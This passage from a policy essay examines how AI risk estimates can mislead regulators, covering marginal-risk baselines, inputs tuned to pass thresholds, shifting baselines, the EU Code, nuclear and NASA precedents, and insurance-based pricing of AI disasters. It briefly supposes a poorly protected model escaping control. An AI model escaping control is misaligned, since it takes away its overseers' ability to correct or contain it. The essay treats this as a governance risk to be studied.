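A regulator could make the same mistake with marginal risk. Suppose one developer reports that its AI model adds 5 percentage points to novices' success rate at some dangerous task, compared with an internet search. Another reports that its model adds 2 points, compared with last year's model, which had itself added 4 points over an internet search. The second model therefore adds 6 points over an internet search, more than the first, even though its reported figure is lower. The differences in baselines and formats that GovAI describes make this kind of error likely in Europe.

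### Inputs chosen to pass a threshold

Koessler and colleagues warn that a risk threshold may give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. When a risk model multiplies its inputs, small changes to each one can greatly lower the result. For example, an estimate of $250 million in damage a year might be the product of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the success rate and the damage per success. If an analyst lowers each input by 25%, the estimate falls to $79 million, and an AI model that was far above a $100 million limit now meets it. If experts disagree about each input by a factor of three, none of these changes looks suspicious on its own.

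Risk estimates can come out too low even when the teams producing them are honest. A team will look for mistakes if its result is above the limit, but will probably stop checking if the result is below it. Errors that raise the estimate therefore get corrected more often than errors that lower it.

There is no public evidence that an AI developer has adjusted a risk model to pass a threshold, and few developers have a numerical threshold to pass. The nearest example is Anthropic's one-sided follow-up to its staff survey, though METR had no reason to suspect strong pressure. NASA's shuttle estimates are a clearer warning, because estimators closer to the people who had to defend the programme gave lower estimates of the risk.

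### Shifting baselines

A regulator that compares each new AI model only with the previous one can approve a series of small increases in risk that add up to a large one. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 10% relative to the previous model, the final risk is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times the original. A yearly risk of 1% would become about 2.6%.

Several companies' policies allow comparisons of this kind. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to weaken its safeguards if a competitor passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, because the risk Anthropic added would then be small. OpenAI's policy had a similar clause, but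 required that overall risk not rise meaningfully and that OpenAI's safeguards stay stronger than the competitor's.

The companies argue that strong safeguards on one AI model achieve little if criminals can use a less protected one. Williams and colleagues reply that this is true only if criminals know about the less protected model, can easily switch to it and would gain nothing from using both. They think the last condition is unlikely to hold. The argument is even weaker for accidents, which increase with the number of users, and for loss of control. If one poorly protected model has a 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is about 2%. A company would also need to know how capable its competitor's model is and how well its safeguards work, which is hard to establish even for its own model.

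They compare this with an airline industry in which a company could relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. No aviation regulator would accept that. European transport rules do use existing systems as a baseline, but they require a new system to be at least as safe overall as those already in service.

The EU Code has a milder form of this problem. A signatory can skip independent external evaluations if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model's benchmark scores must be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error, though signatories may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. On a benchmark of 500 tasks of which models solve about half, the standard error of the difference between two scores is about 3 percentage points. A rise of 2 points could not be distinguished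 from chance, but ten such rises in succession would add up to 20 points. The Code limits this drift by letting a newly released model serve as the next reference only after its own full risk assessment. Keeping the same reference model throughout would be a simpler protection.

Nobody has shown that the clauses allowing shifting baselines have caused AI risk to build up. Risk did build up at NASA, where, according to Feynman, launch standards gradually loosened because officials accepted that a risk they had taken before without an accident was safe to take again. On one earlier flight, hot gas had burned a third of the way through a rubber seal in a booster rocket, and NASA described this as a safety factor of three. The design didn't allow for any burning, and a failed seal later destroyed Challenger.

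### Estimates that are too high

Weak estimates can also cause unnecessary alarm. Trudy Bell and Karl Esch (1989) report in *IEEE Spectrum* that early in the Apollo programme NASA asked General Electric for the probability of landing astronauts on the Moon and returning them safely. General Electric's estimate was below 5%. NASA's leadership feared that such numbers could do irreparable harm and stopped the work. Six of the seven missions that set out to land then succeeded. NASA's distrust of numerical risk estimates carried over to the shuttle programme, so the far too pessimistic Apollo estimate helped to leave NASA without a proper estimate for the shuttle when it needed one.

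Forecasters also overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory trial. A regulator that had restricted biology tools because of that forecast would have burdened researchers for much less protection than it expected. Overestimates are also harder to discover than underestimates, because if a government blocks a model and no harm follows, people can credit the ban.

### What risk thresholds can do

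Koessler and colleagues advise deriving capability thresholds from a risk threshold. Suppose, for example, that a regulator decides no AI model may add more than $200 million to expected yearly damage from cybercrime. Analysts would then estimate the added damage for models of increasing ability.

| Hardest tasks the AI model can solve | Estimated added damage per year | If the estimate is three times too low |
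|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | $20 million | $60 million |
| Level 2 | $60 million | $180 million |
| Level 3 | $150 million | $450 million |
| Level 4 | $400 million | $1.2 billion |

If the regulator trusts the estimates, it can require extra safeguards from level 4, but if it allows for a threefold error, it has to require them from level 3. After that, the developer only needs to test what its model can do, which is easier to check than a new risk estimate for every release. But any error in the original table affects every later decision, so the regulator has to revise the table when attackers or defences change.

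Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to choose the $200 million figure. Choosing it requires weighing harms against benefits and deciding how much safeguards may cost and how to treat uncertainty, and a company has an interest in all three. They add that a limit fixed in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. But the company may then be tempted to adjust the estimate instead, so a fixed limit works best if someone else checks the estimate.

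British nuclear regulation is an example of a less rigid design. For the risk of death to a member of the public, it has an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 a year and a lower line at 1 in a million a year, below which the risk is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. This suits uncertain estimates, because an operator has the same duty whether the risk is 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 500,000.

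SaferAI wants regulators to use numbers more directly. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Chloé Touzet and colleagues argue that scenarios without estimates can't support decisions that trade one risk against another. They outline a system in which developers build risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with a limit before certifying a release. These risk models would give outsiders far more to examine than a rating of "low" does. But when an estimate has a 200-fold range, comparing it with a limit often won't show whether the risk is below that limit. The nuclear history supports requiring risk models from developers now, but waiting for better evidence before regulators pass or fail an AI model on its total risk estimate alone.

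Touzet and colleagues don't want regulators to rely on probabilities alone. They compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probabilistic estimates with deterministic guarantees. These are requirements that must hold in a given situation, however unlikely it is. For example, an American reactor's safety systems must still work if any single component fails. This requirement protects people even if the component's estimated failure rate is wrong by a factor of a hundred.

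Such guarantees are hard to give for AI because developers can't prove how a trained model will behave. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems with provable properties. In the meantime, a regulator could demand guarantees about a model's surroundings. A computer with no network connection can't attack other computers over the internet, whatever the model on it does. But someone has to check that the computer really has no connection, as Anthropic's hacking tests showed.

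### Pricing an AI disaster

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes a different source of numbers. The US government has for years required insurers to estimate what hypothetical terrorist attacks, which the Treasury can describe, would cost them. Carpenter wants it to run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The existing exercise is part of a programme that Congress created after the attacks of 11 September 2001, under which the government shares insurers' losses from terrorism.

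For AI, the Treasury might describe a cyberattack that shuts down a large cloud provider for a week. Because every insurer would price the same event, their answers would be comparable, unlike the estimates AI developers now publish. Insurers also know things that developers don't, such as how many of their customers depend on the same provider and would claim at once.

However, this kind of exercise estimates how much damage the attack would cause, not how likely it is. If insurers agree that the shutdown would cost $30 billion, the expected yearly loss is $300 million if the yearly probability is 1%, but $3 million if it is 0.01%. The exercise also misses losses that nobody has insured, and it can't put a price on extinction. Carpenter's proposal would therefore be most useful for large but survivable disasters, where a government needs to know whether companies could pay for the damage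 they cause.

### What to demand with a number

A regulator can demand the information that would show that a risk estimate is weak, though it can't make the estimate strong. The EU Code already requires some of this information.

| What the developer supplies | What it would reveal | Position under the EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| A range, with both the median and the average | A decision that depends on which figure the developer chose | Optional, since a rating in words is enough |
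| A list of scenarios left out, with reasons | A partial estimate presented as a total | Not explicitly required |
| The result against one fixed, dated baseline | A gradual rise, or a comparison of unlike estimates | Not required |
| A dated record of changes to inputs, with the result before and after each | Inputs adjusted to pass a threshold | Key decisions on request, but no such record |
| The risk with safeguards and without them | How much depends on safeguards that might fail | Required |
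| Conditions under which the risk would no longer be acceptable | An estimate that has gone out of date | Required |

The record of changes would take little work to keep, and it would be hard to fake if the developer had to file its first estimate before running the final tests. A regulator could then see that an estimate had fallen from $250 million to $79 million, and ask for the evidence behind each change. The fixed baseline takes little more work, because a developer can run the same benchmarks on an old model and a new one.

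The European Commission's Code also requires developers to supply at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. With enough samples, officials could check whether an automatic grader had missed failures, an error that no uncertainty range around the final estimate would account for.

Regulators should also ask the engineers who test an AI model for their own risk estimates, separately from the company's official one and without their managers present. Asking NASA's engineers this way before the Challenger launch would have revealed a thousandfold difference between their estimates and the official one.
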